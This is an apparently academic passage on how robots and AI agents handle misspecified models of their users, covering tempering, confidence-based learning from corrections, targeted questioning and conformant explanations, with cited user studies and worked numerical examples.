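The agent also has to decide what to do for a user it can't describe. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) discusses a related difficulty with unforeseen events. A rational person may refuse to bet for or against something because of what might follow if an unforeseen event occurred, and the usual theory needs another way to assign values to such events. Similarly, a robot could assign a 20% probability to "some other kind of commander" and not know which explanation would satisfy that person. Tests from 2025 or 2026 of this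 kind of leftover hypothesis in user models are hard to find.

A richer set of candidate user models is more informative than a leftover category. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) inferred how quickly its user forgot and learned to step in only rarely for users with good memories. The simulated users differed in the memory-decay rate it was trying to infer, so the test doesn't show how it would treat someone whose memory fails in another way. Jewson also recommends better models where practical, but warns that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

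### Lowering confidence

An agent can also give the evidence less weight. Jewson describes a method called tempering, which raises the probability of the data under each candidate to a power *w* below 1. With *w* = 0.5, the log-odds in the guesser example fall from 5.8 to 2.9, so the odds after 20 answers are about 18 to 1 instead of 340 to 1.

The agent still concludes that the user is the guesser, but more slowly. If the user is one of the two candidates, the agent needs twice as many answers to reach the same confidence. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose *w*, but in general no single value gives the right amount of uncertainty about every unknown.

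Tempering with a fixed *w* slows learning from every user. A more selective approach lowers confidence only when the user's behaviour fits none of the candidates. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues developed it in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) for robots that predict where pedestrians will walk. Later work on it includes *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

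*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to learning what people want. The robot estimates both the person's goals, θ, and the consistency of the person's choices in the Boltzmann rule, β. If some goal explains the behaviour well, the estimate of β is high. If no goal does, the estimate is low, and the robot treats the behaviour as something it can't explain.

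One test of this used a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people guided the arm away from the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they guided it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every goal.

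For corrections during a task, the robot uses a simpler rule. If a push changes the features of its path by ΔΦ, and *q* is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push, it updates the weights of its goals by

θ_new = θ_old − α *q* ΔΦ,

where α sets the size of the step. When *q* is 1, this is the ordinary learning rule, and when *q* is 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. The poorly explained case acts as a leftover hypothesis for a single correction, with a built-in answer to what the robot should do about it. To estimate *q*, however, the researchers needed earlier examples in which they knew what people were trying to correct.

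In a study with 12 other participants, people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this method led to significantly lower regret than ordinary learning (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because the method prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

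The method can also give wrong results. From a different starting position, some people who guided the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The opposite error occurred with distance from the table, a feature the robot already had. Its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately, but people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained. Bobu and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people choose, and that the more goals a robot considers, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit.

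This remedy works worst in the earlier two-room example. The wrong goal fits the commander's choices perfectly there, so the robot would become more confident.

### Asking about the gaps

If the agent can tell which part of its model is weak, it can ask about that part. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests further demonstrations of whatever its user taught poorly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object in *Asking Smarter Questions* that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled. Their robot instead shows the user two possible movements and asks which is better.

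The robot first sorts the features of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it had inferred about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones probably matter little. It then asks mostly about the poorly taught features, because it is most uncertain about those. It can also tell the user which feature to focus on.

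In simulations, this led to choices that scored an average of 13.0% higher than those made with the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, the new starting distribution and the advice about what to focus on each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than separately.

Participants answered ten questions per task, which is a lot for a busy commander. Some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several. In simulations with only one poorly taught feature, the advice helped at first and then made results worse, because the answers no longer showed how that feature compared with the others.

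The method also depends on the robot correctly classifying which features were poorly taught. When it misclassified a well-taught feature, it discarded good information and had to learn it again. The study with people avoided this risk by giving the robot the correct classification. The list of possible features was also fixed in advance, so the robot could ask how much the laptop mattered but could not discover a concern that wasn't on the list.

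Choosing questions with a misspecified model is also risky because an agent that looks for questions to separate guessers from experts has no reason to choose one that would show the user is neither. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) addresses this problem, and its title lists three requirements for learning from chosen questions when the model is wrong, of which being informative is only one.

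### Falling back on coverage

If an agent's probabilities may be wrong, it can ignore them and give a conformant explanation, which works for every user on its list. In the earlier Fetch robot example, explaining only the arm rule fails for 9% of users if they know each fact with probability 0.1, and for 25% if the probability is 0.5. With penalties of 0.1 per statement and 1 per failure, this short explanation has an expected penalty of 0.19 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. The two-statement conformant explanation has a penalty of 0.20 in both cases, so it is better only in the second.

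Relying on the distribution therefore saves 0.01 if the distribution is right and loses 0.15 if it is wrong in this way. The robot should give the short explanation only if it is more than 94% sure that 0.1 is the right figure. If the penalty for each extra statement were higher, the robot would need less certainty.

The agent could switch from the short explanation to the longer one when the kind of confidence that Bobu and colleagues measure is low. But even the longer explanation covers only beliefs on the agent's list. The commander worried about gas would find the robot's longest explanation as unconvincing as its shortest. To find out why, the robot would have to ask an open question, such as "What worries you about this route?", and be able to add the answer to its vocabulary.
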